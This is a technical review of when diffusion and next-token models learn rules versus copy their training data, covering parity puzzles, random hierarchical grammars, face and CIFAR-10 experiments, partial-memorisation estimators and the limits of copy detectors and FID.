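These levels match the spacing of the images. With black as −1 and white as 1, two images that differ in one pixel are a distance of 2 apart, and they cannot both be valid. The nearest valid neighbour differs in two pixels of the same group and is 2√2, or about 2.8, away. Noise makes neighbouring images hard to tell apart only when it is comparable to half the distance between them. For images that differ in one pixel, the noise on that pixel must exceed 1 in the direction of the opposite colour.

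| Noise level σ | Chance that a pixel changes sign | Average number of wrong pixels out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 31% | 11 |

At σ = 0.2, rounding every pixel restores the image, so knowing the rule adds nothing. At σ = 0.5, a typical image has about one wrong pixel, and a parity check shows which group contains it. At σ = 2, so many pixels are wrong that the parity of a group is almost random, and the rule helps very little.

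This arithmetic does not explain why the losses separated at the lowest levels where they did, since pixels almost never change sign there. The gap in loss between training and unseen images first appeared between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, then spread to lower and higher levels. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the change starts near σ = 1 and affects neighbouring levels because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

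The loss comparison does not prove that these noise levels cause the copying. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They trained one network on 1,000 images, and 92.2% of its outputs were copies. Another, trained on 50,000 images, produced none. They then swapped one network for the other during part of each generation run. When the 50,000-image network replaced the 1,000-image network only between σ = 0.14 and σ = 8.4, the copy rate fell from 92.2% to zero. The reverse swap raised the rate from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at higher or lower noise levels made almost no difference.

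The result at low noise is surprising because the ideal denoiser for a finite dataset copies most strongly there. Dodson and colleagues explain that at low noise, the noisy training images occupy only thin shells around the originals. Training barely constrains the network outside them, so it does not have to behave like the ideal denoiser on new images. At medium noise, the shells cover much more of the space that new images pass through, while the ideal denoiser still favours a single training image.

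Leaving out the risky levels during training also reduced copying. Dodson and colleagues trained on 2,000 photographs of cars and omitted the levels between σ = 1 and σ = 5. The copy rate at the end of training fell from 78.8% to 0.7%, and FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35.

### Four corners of the cube

The possible black-and-white images are the corners of a cube with 36 dimensions. At a fixed noise level, a point is an attractor if the denoiser returns it unchanged and pulls nearby points towards it. The region from which points move towards an attractor is its basin. Wang and colleagues drew the basins on a flat slice through four corners:

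- a, a training image
- b, a valid image outside the training set that differs from a in two pixels of one group
- c and d, two invalid images, each of which differs from a in one of those pixels and from b in the other.

The four points form a square with sides of length 2, and a and b sit at opposite corners.

At step 14,000, all four corners were attractors with basins of similar size. The network had learned legal pixel values but did not yet favour valid images.

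By step 119,000, the basins of a and b had expanded into those of c and d. To calculate how far a perfect rule learner would move the boundary, we can start with a group of three white pixels, (1, 1, 1), and gradually change the first to −1, which breaks the rule. A denoiser that has learned only the legal pixel values switches its prediction for that pixel at 0, halfway along. At σ = 0.5, a denoiser that has learned the rule switches only at about −0.91, because the other two pixels are strong evidence that the first should be white. The valid image's basin then covers about 96% of the line to its invalid neighbour.

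The basins of a and b were still about equal at this stage, so the network had no visible bias toward the image it had trained on. This fits the losses, which were the same for training images and unseen valid images.

At step 492,000, a's basin had spread into b's, so the denoiser now pulled some points towards a even though they lay closer to b. At the minimum of the training loss, b would have no basin.

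Wang and colleagues checked that this pattern held beyond one slice. They tested points along straight lines from each of 30 training images towards an invalid neighbour, a valid neighbour and the nearest other training image. On average, the basins grew between steps 14,000 and 119,000 and again by step 492,000, and the later growth was greatest towards valid neighbours.

The spread of these basins may also explain why accuracy dips slightly as copying starts. To move from b to a, a generation run must change two pixels. If it has changed only one when the noise runs low, it is near c or d, and it can get stuck there because even the invalid corners are still attractors at low noise. On this account, the pull towards training images produces the extra errors, so accuracy among non-copies can fall a little without any loss of the learned parity rule.

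Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found the same order of events in photographs. They trained networks on 1,024 greyscale faces and estimated the size of a basin from how much noise an image could take and still be recovered. Basins around training images grew during training, while those around unseen faces shrank. The held-out loss reached its minimum at 45,000 steps. By 65,000 steps the denoiser was pulling points inwards more strongly around training faces than around unseen ones, but the first copies did not appear until 90,000 steps. With larger datasets, both the stronger pull and the copies came later.

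Verma and colleagues also repeatedly added a little noise to outputs and denoised them, which produced copies that ordinary generation missed. In a network trained on 4,096 faces, 500 repetitions raised the share of copies from 0.1% to above 30%. The method also recovered training faces from an earlier checkpoint that produced no copies in ordinary generation, so a copy rate of zero does not prove that a network has stored no training images. However, some runs settled on stable images that matched no training example, especially early in training, so a stable output does not by itself establish memorisation.

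### Following the same noise through training

The 2,048 starting noises were the same at every checkpoint and the generation method added no further randomness, so any change in an output came from a change in the network. Wang and colleagues sorted each output into one of four states: unclear pixel values, clear values that break the rule, valid and novel, or copied.

Outputs from different starting noises began to follow the rule at almost the same time. Copying began at much more scattered times, and an output could become a copy, turn novel and later become a copy again. Between 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, outputs that broke the rule were usually valid again by the next checkpoint, which supports the idea that these errors are a side effect. Both novel and copied outputs were more likely to stay as they were than to change. The copy rate rose steadily because only slightly more outputs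 changed from novel to copied than from copied to novel.

The outputs moved closer to the training set before the copy rate crossed its threshold. Wang and colleagues counted the pixels in which each output differed from the nearest training image. This distance fell between 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps for every group size. The decline also occurred among valid outputs that were not copies.

At G = 3 with 4,096 training images, a perfect rule learner that drew evenly from all valid images would produce outputs that differ from the nearest training image by about six pixels on average. Further training would not change that figure. If a model's average distance to the nearest training image keeps falling after it has learned the rule, the model is therefore moving towards its training data, even if its copy rate is still at the baseline. Its outputs late in the generalisation window count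 as new under the exact-match test but are closer to the training set than they would be by chance.

### Parity in next-token models

Wang and colleagues trained next-token transformers on the same puzzles to see whether these events are specific to diffusion. They turned each image into a string of 36 bits, which the model processed from left to right. The standard model had six layers and about 22 million parameters, with the same depth and width as the standard diffusion network. They trained for 100,000 steps, again with 256 examples per step.

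The order of events was the same. For groups of up to six bits, the models learned the rule and later began to copy. Larger groups again delayed rule learning but had little effect on copying, which depended mainly on the number of training strings:

memorisation time ≈ 2.1 × N^0.97.

For N = 4,096 the formula gives about 6,700 steps, roughly 1/70 as many as for the diffusion model. By then the model has seen each string about 420 times, compared with about 29,000 times for diffusion. Separate fits for each group size give about 5,300 to 9,300 steps.

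Next-token models also learned the rule sooner, but their generalisation window was much shorter. At N = 4,096, copying started after 6,700 steps, so the window could not have lasted much longer than that, whereas the diffusion model's window at G = 3 lasted more than 450,000 steps. Copying also took over more abruptly. The copy rate reached 100% within a few thousand steps at N = 4,096, while in the diffusion model it was still rising at the end of a million-step run.

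At G = 6, the rule-learning time varied between seeds from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps. Copying would normally have started before the later part of that range, so some of the accuracy of a run that first passed 90% that late may have come from copying.

#### Where in the string the losses separate

The three-way loss comparison gave the same result for next-token models. The loss on random strings separated from the other two when the model learned the rule, and the losses on training strings and unseen valid strings separated from each other when copying began. The loss on unseen valid strings fell and then rose.

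Wang and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in the string. When the model learned the rule, the loss changed at the last bit of each group, because the earlier bits determine that bit. On valid strings, the loss there fell from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, towards zero. Random strings break the rule at that position half of the time, so a confident model has a higher loss on them than a coin toss would. If the model gives the forbidden bit a probability of 1%, its average loss there is about 2.3.

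When copying began, the losses on training and unseen strings separated at every position after about the eleventh. This may be because several training strings share each early prefix, so memorisation barely helps a model predict the next bit, while a later prefix often identifies a single string. With G = 6, the first ten bits include nine free choices, which gives 512 possible prefixes, each shared by about eight of the 4,096 training strings. After fourteen bits there are 4,096 possible prefixes, or about one training string for each. If this explanation is right, doubling the training set should make the losses separate about one free bit later.

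In language models trained on ordinary text, exact copying similarly lags behind changes in the loss. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. It counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on passages it would eventually memorise separated from the loss on comparison passages within 256 steps for frequently repeated text and 1,000 steps for rare text. Many individual tokens became predictable before the model could reproduce the whole passage.

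#### Why next-token models may copy sooner

A next-token model receives the same prefixes each time a training string is repeated, while a diffusion model receives new noise. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this noise acts like extra training data, which would explain why diffusion models are slower at both rule learning and copying.

Research on language models gives this idea some indirect support. Masked diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. As *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) points out, hiding tokens can turn a sequence of length L into 2^L different inputs, while a next-token model gets only L prefixes. For a 36-bit string, that is about 69 billion inputs instead of 36.

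In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models for 120 passes through the same three billion tokens. The held-out loss of an ordinary next-token model began to rise after about 10,000 steps. When they hid random input tokens but kept the next-token objective, the loss continued to fall and closely followed that of a full diffusion model. This suggests that most of the diffusion model's resistance to overfitting came from varying the input.

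By contrast, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that hiding some input tokens did not stop next-token models from overfitting, but training on the tokens in several orders delayed it. The amount of hidden text may explain part of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues found that hiding 10% of tokens was not enough and hiding 30% was. Both studies measured overfitting on text, and hiding tokens is different from adding Gaussian noise to pixels. A more direct test would be to hide random bits while training a next-token model on parity and see whether copying starts later.

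A larger model also starts copying sooner. In a next-token model with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, copying at N = 4,096 begins near 3,400 steps, about half as many as the standard model needs. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, similarly found that larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise random strings of 100 bits. These strings have no rule to learn, so the larger models' speed cannot come from learning a rule better. Eichin and colleagues, however, found no such advantage for larger models in Pythia.

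Nguyen and colleagues also found that models became faster at memorising as they trained. When the researchers replaced all the training strings with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. This speed-up might contribute to the abrupt rise of copying in the parity models, but the parity experiments did not test this.

#### Weight decay

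Stronger weight decay delayed copying in the next-token models. Wang and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0 to 10 at G = 6 and N = 4,096. A strength of 0.3, thirty times their usual setting, gave the longest interval between rule learning and copying. At 1 and above, both slowed down and the interval shrank. They compare this with earlier work on small transformers, in which weight decay suppresses memorisation more than it delays learning the rule. Rule-learning times at G = 6 vary about tenfold between seeds, so the evidence that weight decay delays copying is stronger than the evidence that 0.3 is the best value.

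The weight decay sweep that showed little effect in the diffusion models stopped at 0.05, so it did not test the strength that worked best for next-token models. Gao and colleagues also needed strong weight decay to improve next-token models on ordinary text. The common setting of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, but 0.5 raised the average score on six language benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%.

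## Strings from a random grammar

Unlike a parity puzzle, which has only one kind of constraint, a grammar constrains short stretches of a string, longer stretches and the whole string, so a model can learn some of its rules and miss others. Copied training strings obey every rule, so if a model starts copying late in training, its errors on the rules it missed can disappear. The accuracy curve then looks the same as if the model had learned those rules.

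### A small random grammar

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars that generate each string from a tree. They used it to study classifiers, and later researchers trained generative models on the strings.

To make a string, a program starts with one symbol and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for L rounds, until only letters remain. The grammars can also use longer groups, but the experiments below use pairs. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m possible expansions. The program draws the expansions at random once, when it sets up the grammar. No two symbols share an expansion, and in the basic version a symbol's m expansions are equally likely.

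Here is a grammar with L = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

| Top symbol | Expansions | Middle symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | pq, rr | p | ab, cc |
| Y | qp, pr | q | ba, ac |
| Z | qr, rp | r | bb, ca |

If the program starts with X, it might expand X to pq, then p to ab and q to ac, which gives the string abac. Because ab and cc both come from p, they are interchangeable, so ccac is valid too. There are three starting symbols and three expansions with two options each, so 3 × 2³ = 24 of the 81 possible strings are valid. In general, a grammar with v starting symbols, m options per expansion and L levels of expansion has v·m^(2^L − 1) valid strings.

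Levels are numbered upwards from the letters. The string aaba breaks a level-1 rule, because no symbol expands to aa. The string abcc follows the level-1 rules but breaks a level-2 rule, because both of its pairs come from p and no symbol expands to pp. A model that had learned only the legal pairs and combined them at random would produce a legal string two thirds of the time in this grammar, but almost never in a deeper grammar with more symbols.

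### How much data each level needs

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, trained diffusion models on such strings and checked the outputs against the rules of each level. In this kind of diffusion, noise replaces letters with random ones, and the network learns to predict the originals. With small training sets, the outputs obeyed only the lowest-level rules. Larger sets added the higher levels one at a time, and learning the rules up to level l took about

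v·m^(l+1) examples.

The formula comes from comparing a signal with its background noise. To get beyond single pairs, a network has to learn which pairs are interchangeable, and it can do this from the contexts in which they appear. In the small grammar, ab and cc appear equally often in each context because both stand for p. Once the network treats interchangeable pairs as one symbol, it can learn which pairs of these new symbols are interchangeable, and so on up the tree.

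The signal at each stage is the correlation between a letter and a pair of symbols elsewhere in the string. If their branches of the tree meet at level l, its typical size is 1/√(v³m^(l+2)). In a sample of N strings, chance produces correlations of about 1/√(v²mN). The two are equal when N = v·m^(l+1), and with fewer strings the signal is too small to distinguish from chance.

Each further level therefore needs m times as much data. With m = 4, doubling the length of the strings quadruples the number of examples needed. This growth is much slower than for parity, because the random rules leave some correlation between pairs of symbols at every level, whereas smaller subsets of a parity group carry no information.

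The network can learn the lowest level from about v·m examples, fewer than the formula suggests. A pair of letters has no inner structure, so the network can only memorise the v·m legal pairs, much as a parity model could store a table of groups.

The formula describes how the data requirement grows but doesn't give an exact cut-off. Favero and colleagues set the threshold at the training set size where half of the outputs obeyed the top-level rules, and they report that the requirement grew in the same way with other cut-offs. A simple program that grouped blocks of letters by their measured correlations needed a similar amount of data, which supports the idea that the networks use these correlations.

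The models still learned the lower levels first when Favero and colleagues supplied new strings at every training step, so copying cannot explain the order in which the levels appear. A diffusion language model showed a similar progression during a single pass through about ten billion tokens of web text. It produced unrelated words after 100 million tokens, locally coherent phrases after a billion, and passages that stayed coherent for longer after ten billion.

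*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that the schedule and speed of learning also depend on how sparse the grammar's rules are, meaning whether each symbol uses only a few rules or a number that grows with the vocabulary. It studied transformers that predict the last of four tokens.

### Errors that fall only because of copying

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) tracked rule-breaking and copying in the same generated strings throughout training. Their first grammar had v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3, so each string had eight letters. Learning the full grammar should take about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples. The network had about 400 million parameters, easily enough to store the training set. At each checkpoint the researchers generated 1,024 strings, checked them against the grammar and compared them with the training set.

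With fewer than 4,096 training strings, errors fell only when copying began. With 256 strings, for example, the model produced valid strings only as it began to reproduce its training set. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, errors fell below 15% after roughly 4,000 steps, before copying started. Copying started later in proportion to the number of training strings, so the model also had longer to generalise without copying when trained on the larger set.

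These successes are stronger evidence of rule learning than the parity results. The grammar has 1,024 valid four-letter blocks, and the 16,384 training strings contain 32,768 blocks, so the model could have stored every valid block. But joining stored blocks at random would have made only a quarter of its strings valid. At least 85% of its outputs were valid, while copying was still near the coincidence baseline of 6%, which is the training set's share of the 262,144 valid strings. About 84% or more of the non-copies were therefore valid, so the model must have learned something about which blocks can go together, including combinations it had never seen.

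#### A grammar too deep for its training set

The second grammar had v = 16, m = 3 and L = 5, so its strings were 32 letters long. The researchers trained on only 1,024 of them. The table compares the threshold for each level with the observed result.

| Level | Letters covered | Threshold, 16 × 3^(l+1) | Valid blocks of this length | Result with N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 144 | 48 | Learned before copying |
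| 2 | 4 | 432 | 432 | Learned before copying |
| 3 | 8 | 1,296 | 34,992 | Borderline |
| 4 | 16 | 3,888 | 230 million | Errors fall only with copying |
| 5 | 32 | 11,664 | 9.9 million billion | Errors fall only with copying |

Errors at levels 1 and 2 fell at different times, roughly in proportion to each level's threshold. Errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only when the model began to reproduce training strings. The model had too little data to learn these top two levels, and the valid long-range structure in its outputs came from the copies. A check of the outputs at the end of training would still have suggested that it had learned all five levels.

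The objection about stored tables applies even to the levels that the model learned. The training set contains 8,192 four-letter blocks, an average of about 19 for each valid one, so a model could follow levels 1 and 2 by memorising blocks. At level 3, the training strings contain at most 12% of the valid blocks, so a model could not produce the full range by memorisation alone.

#### The phase diagram

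Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart summarise their results in a diagram of training time against the number of training examples. It has three regions:

- partial generalisation, where outputs obey the lower levels only
- full generalisation, where they obey the whole grammar and are new
- memorisation, where they are increasingly copies.

As in the parity puzzles, more data delays copying but not rule learning, as long as N is above the threshold for the level in question. A model trained on enough strings therefore reaches full generalisation before it memorises, while a model trained on too few goes straight from partial generalisation to memorisation.

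If training stops before copying starts, a model above the threshold follows the whole grammar, but one below it makes many long-range errors. Further training on the same strings would remove these errors only by making the model copy those strings, so correcting the errors would require more data.

The border between partial generalisation and memorisation is probably less sharp than it appears in the diagram. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart found that two models trained on separate sets of strings made similar predictions until copying began. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used a related grammar with four levels and unequal rule frequencies, and found that such models began to make different predictions before copying started. They had found the same early divergence in their face generators.

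To see which levels were involved, Garnier-Brun and colleagues also computed denoisers that ignored the upper levels of the grammar. A network trained on 12,000 strings first came closest to the denoiser that lacked only the top level. It then continued to improve towards the full grammar, but depended increasingly on its training strings. With 5,000 strings, this dependence began two levels from the top and lasted longer, and with 70,000 it was negligible. A model with too little data for a level can therefore learn a rough version of it, tied to the training strings, well before it copies any of them. The researchers compared the networks at the amount of noise where missing levels matter most, which may have made the dependence easier to detect.

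### Copying parts before whole strings

A search for exact copies cannot detect a string that joins the first half of one training string to the second half of another. If the string obeys the grammar, it counts as novel-valid, even though the model may have copied both halves.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of partial memorisation in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. Their grammar had L = 4, v = 6 and m = 4, which allows about 6.4 billion valid strings of 16 letters. They trained on 20,000 distinct strings. By the formula above, learning the full grammar requires about 6,100, so the models had enough data.

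They also made some strings more typical than others. At one level of the tree, the four expansions of each symbol had unequal probabilities, with the probability of the k-th expansion proportional to 1/k^α. For α = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. A string is typical if it mostly uses the likelier expansions, and a larger α makes the strings more alike.

#### Correcting for chance matches

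The coincidence baseline for whole strings is about one in 322,000. It is much higher for half-strings, because there are only 98,304 valid halves and the training set contains 40,000, including some repeats. It also differs between common and rare halves. If the uneven choice is the one that starts each half, with the probabilities above, the training set should contain roughly 54% of the valid halves that use the most common expansion and 18% of those that use the rarest. A perfect rule learner would therefore appear to copy common halves three times as often as rare ones.

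Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this with an estimator called λ. They suppose that the model copies a part from the training set with probability λ and otherwise picks evenly among all valid parts of the same kind. Let f be the coverage, meaning the fraction of those valid parts that occur in the training set. If the model generates N_g valid parts, the expected number found in the training set is

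N_c = N_g(λ + (1 − λ)f).

Solving for λ gives

λ = (N_c − N_g f) / (N_g(1 − f)).

Suppose a model generates 1,000 valid parts, the coverage f is 0.2, and 360 of the parts occur in the training set. Chance alone would account for 200. The excess is 160 out of a possible 800, so λ = 0.2. A model that copied 200 parts and picked the other 800 at random would match another 160 by chance, for the same total of 360. With a sample of this size, the estimate is uncertain by about 0.02. For whole strings, f is almost zero, so λ reduces to the ordinary copy rate among valid outputs.

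To calculate λ, a researcher must know which symbol and expansion produced each part, and how many valid alternatives there were. This information is available for an artificial grammar but not for ordinary text or photographs. The estimator also counts any excess of training parts as copying. λ would therefore be positive for a model that had stored no strings but had trouble producing certain valid combinations that happened to be missing from the training set.

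#### What the models copied first

In the grammar experiments, λ rose for half-strings before any whole training strings appeared in the output, and it rose first for the most common expansions. A model with a copy rate of zero could therefore still be relying on memorised parts of strings instead of combining freely. In the smallest networks, whole-string copying barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes through the data, but λ still showed partial memorisation.

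Whole strings followed the same order. The researchers generated 100,000 strings at each checkpoint and recorded when each training string first appeared. On average, more probable strings appeared earlier than less probable ones. Duplicates cannot explain this, because every training string was unique. Chance cannot explain it either, because given the probabilities above, a perfect rule learner should produce even the most probable string in only about one batch in 350.

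This result contradicts the expectation that a model copies unusual examples first. Once the model has learned the general pattern, unusual examples account for most of the remaining loss, so training would be expected to concentrate on them. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite classifiers that do memorise outliers and mislabelled examples after learning the rest. In their diffusion models, the training signal from features shared by many strings seems to have mattered more.

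The preference disappeared when the uneven choice was at the top of the tree. The researchers suggest this is because a network discovers a symbol from its correlations with the rest of the string, and the top symbol covers the whole string, leaving nothing outside it to correlate with. They add that they may have checked the models too rarely to detect a small effect.

Strings may also appear in the output in a different order from the one in which the network stores them. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) added unusual images to a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, some once and others up to 32 times. In 100,000 generated images, an added image appeared only if the training set contained at least about eight copies of it, however unusual it was.

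They then looked for stored images without relying on generation. They passed an image through the denoiser repeatedly at a fixed noise level and found the highest level at which it stayed nearly unchanged. By this test, coloured handwritten digits stood out after a single appearance in the training set, whereas ordinary photographs needed eight. The test flagged 88% of the added digits that the model had never generated, with a false-positive rate of 5%. An unusual image can remain stable under the denoiser because it has no close neighbours, yet rarely appear in the output because it makes up so little of the training data. The finding that common examples come first therefore applies to what a model generates, and other methods may still extract rare examples.

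#### Varied data delay copying

Models trained on less uniform data began copying later on average, as expected if they copy rare strings last. They learned the grammar at about the same time whichever level of the tree had the uneven choice, but they copied later when it was at the top. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model sees a rare expansion far more often at the bottom of the tree, where each string involves eight choices, than at the top, where it involves one.

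### The dip in accuracy and its false recovery

The fraction of valid strings rose as the models learned the grammar, fell when copying began, and recovered as copying spread. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out that copies are valid by definition, so the recovery comes from memorisation rather than better use of the grammar.

Copying can raise overall accuracy substantially even when a model's other outputs do not improve. Suppose 95% of a model's outputs are valid before it copies anything. When 10% of its outputs are copies, its overall accuracy has dropped to 80%, so its accuracy among non-copies is (0.80 − 0.10)/0.90, or 78%. If copies then grow to 90% of the output and accuracy among non-copies stays at 78%, overall accuracy rises to 98%. This is higher than the original 95%, although the novel-valid fraction has fallen from 95% to 8%.

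Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that the model recovered from the dip by learning the grammar. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would also select the model that copies most, because accuracy is higher at the end of training than before the dip.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues hypothesise that the dip occurs because the network starts storing training strings in capacity that had supported the grammar. In line with this, the dip was smaller in larger networks, which have more spare capacity. The researchers did not trace individual neurons, so the evidence is indirect. Partly copied strings could also break the grammar, much as half-copied images may explain the slight dip in the parity models.

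### Too much of what is common

As the models began copying, they also produced the most common expansions too often and the rarer ones too seldom. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the output and those in the training set. The divergence fell while the models learned the grammar, then rose as the valid fraction dropped. The researchers call this overproduction of common features "slop", a popular term for bland AI output.

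Rule accuracy cannot detect this problem, because a string that uses only the most common expansions is still valid. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart found that a model whose training was stopped before it began copying used all the expansions about equally often, as it should in a grammar where they are equally likely.

Stopping training when the held-out loss started to rise usually avoided the overproduction, because the loss tended to start rising first. But the gap was short, and in some runs the two changes overlapped. If a developer saves checkpoints too far apart, the chosen one may already favour common features. Smaller networks, which copy less, had a longer period of distorted frequencies.

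#### A check on photographs of faces

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". They used 38 of the labels to estimate how typical each face was, based on how common each feature is and which features tend to occur together. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10,000 of the photographs and generated 50,000 images at each checkpoint.

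The model copied faces with common combinations of features earlier, on average, than faces with rare ones. By the end of training, 29% of its outputs were copies. In a second experiment with only 1,000 photographs, copies reached 98% of the output. The trend was similar but less regular than in the grammar, with a slight upturn in the average copying times.

The networks also went through a phase of overproducing common features. After image quality had levelled off, but before copying was widespread, the generated faces became more typical on average. In a smaller network with 63 million parameters, this phase lasted longer and FID got worse. In the larger network, the phase was not visible in FID.

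The evidence from faces is less direct than the evidence from the grammar. Generated images have no labels, so the researchers used a classifier to assign them. On real photographs, the classifier was right about 91% of the time overall, but only 70% for the hardest label. If it tended to choose the more common label when an image was unclear, some faces would seem more typical than they were. The labels also leave out much of what makes a photograph unusual, such as its background or lighting. The experiment also could not test whether validity dips and recovers, because there is no grammar to check faces against.

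### The order of events in next-token models

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether next-token models also copy common parts first. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) provides related evidence on the order of rule learning and memorisation. It uses a simpler grammar with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every valid string contains one word from each category. The words from five of the categories always appear in the same category order, and the word from the sixth comes either before or after them.

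The researchers measured the probability, in bits, that the model gave to each string, rather than having it generate strings. Fewer bits mean a higher probability. A model that gave all 60 words equal probability at every position would need 35.4 bits per string. There are two million valid strings, so a model that had learned the grammar perfectly but gave them all equal probability would need log₂(2,000,000), or 20.9 bits. If a model needs fewer bits than that for its training strings, it must have stored something about them beyond the grammar.

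Early in training, the figures for training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed close to that value for a million steps. In the two larger models, the figure for training strings later dropped below 20.9 bits while the figure for held-out strings rose above it, and both changes were greatest in the largest model. The probabilities of all strings must add up to one, so any extra probability for the training strings has to come from other strings. The rise for held-out strings therefore does not by itself show that the larger models broke the grammar more often.

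## Photographs, where no rule can be checked

A program can check a string from an artificial grammar against every rule. Nobody can write down the constraints that all photographs of faces obey, so a face generator's rule accuracy can't be measured. Marion and Wu instead describe such models by their fidelity and novelty. Fidelity is how well the generated images match the true distribution, including their visual quality, and novelty is the absence of copies. Neither is enough alone, because pure noise is perfectly novel and a model that copies its training examples has high fidelity.

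These two measures are harder to combine than rule accuracy and the copy rate, because fidelity is measured over a whole set of images. No single copy contributes a fixed amount that a researcher could subtract.

### How copies improve FID

FID is the usual measure of fidelity. To compute it, a program passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the values in one of its last layers. It then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features for the generated images and for the reference images, and compares the two sets:

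FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the features' spread and correlations differ. The formula doesn't compare individual images. A model that copied every training image equally often would produce the same mean and covariance as the training set, so it would score as well against unseen photographs as the training set itself does.

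A simplified case with a single feature shows how copying lowers the FID. The formula then reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose that real photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model's new images have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the FID is 1. If copies replace half of the outputs, the FID falls to 0.26, and if they replace 90%, it falls to 0.01, although the remaining new images are no better than before.

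A researcher could remove the copies and compute FID on the remaining images. Every checkpoint would need the same number of remaining images, because FID depends on sample size. The result would also depend on how accurately the researcher could identify copies.

### Two kinds of copy detector

The simplest tests for copying compare pixels. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured the distance from each output to its nearest and second-nearest training images. They counted the output as a copy if the first distance was less than a third of the second. A ratio works better than a fixed distance because a plain or blurry image can lie close to many training images without copying any of them. Favero and colleagues used the same test on photographs in the study that also tracked copying in artificial grammars.

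The ratio test misses several kinds of copying. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, a copy of one is also close to the other, and the ratio can stay above a third. A mirrored, shifted or recoloured copy can be far from its original in pixel distance. The test can also miss collages of parts from several images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained a network on 100 photographs of bedrooms and found that its outputs combined patches of different training images.

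The test also becomes stricter as the training set grows, because a larger dataset usually brings the second-nearest training image closer to the output. If the nearest image is at distance 2, the output counts as a copy when the second nearest is at distance 7, but not when it is at distance 5. This could make copying seem to start later on larger datasets. However, Bonnaire and colleagues found the same relationship with higher and lower thresholds, and their loss curves, which do not depend on the test, shifted with N in the same way.

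Other detectors compare features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. Marion and Wu used SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies of an image, and counted an output as a copy if its cosine similarity to any training image was above 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This method can recognise some edited copies that a pixel comparison would miss. But a fixed cut-off may also flag different photographs of similar scenes, and may miss an output that copies only a few details.

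Comparing real photographs with each other gives a baseline for chance resemblance. Favero and colleagues used this baseline after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on 8,192 captioned images. They measured the SSCD similarity between each of 200 outputs and its closest training image. After 8,192 steps, the outputs were about as similar to the training set as real images in the collection were to each other. By 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled. They searched only the fine-tuning images, so they could not detect copies of images from the much larger collection on which the model had originally trained.

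### When quality settles and copying begins

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 CelebA photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. Their standard network had about four million parameters. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and computed FID against 10,000 unseen photographs.

FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 × N steps, where N is the number of training images. That works out to about 307,000 steps for N = 1,024 and 9.8 million for N = 32,768. At 190,000 steps, the model trained on 1,024 images had an FID of 35.1 and produced no copies, but by 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its outputs were copies.

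The pattern resembles the parity results, with the time at which FID settles in place of the rule-learning time. With about 330 training photographs, copying begins just as FID settles, so a model trained on fewer would begin copying before its quality had settled. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width, so this number of photographs stayed about the same for networks with one to sixteen million parameters.

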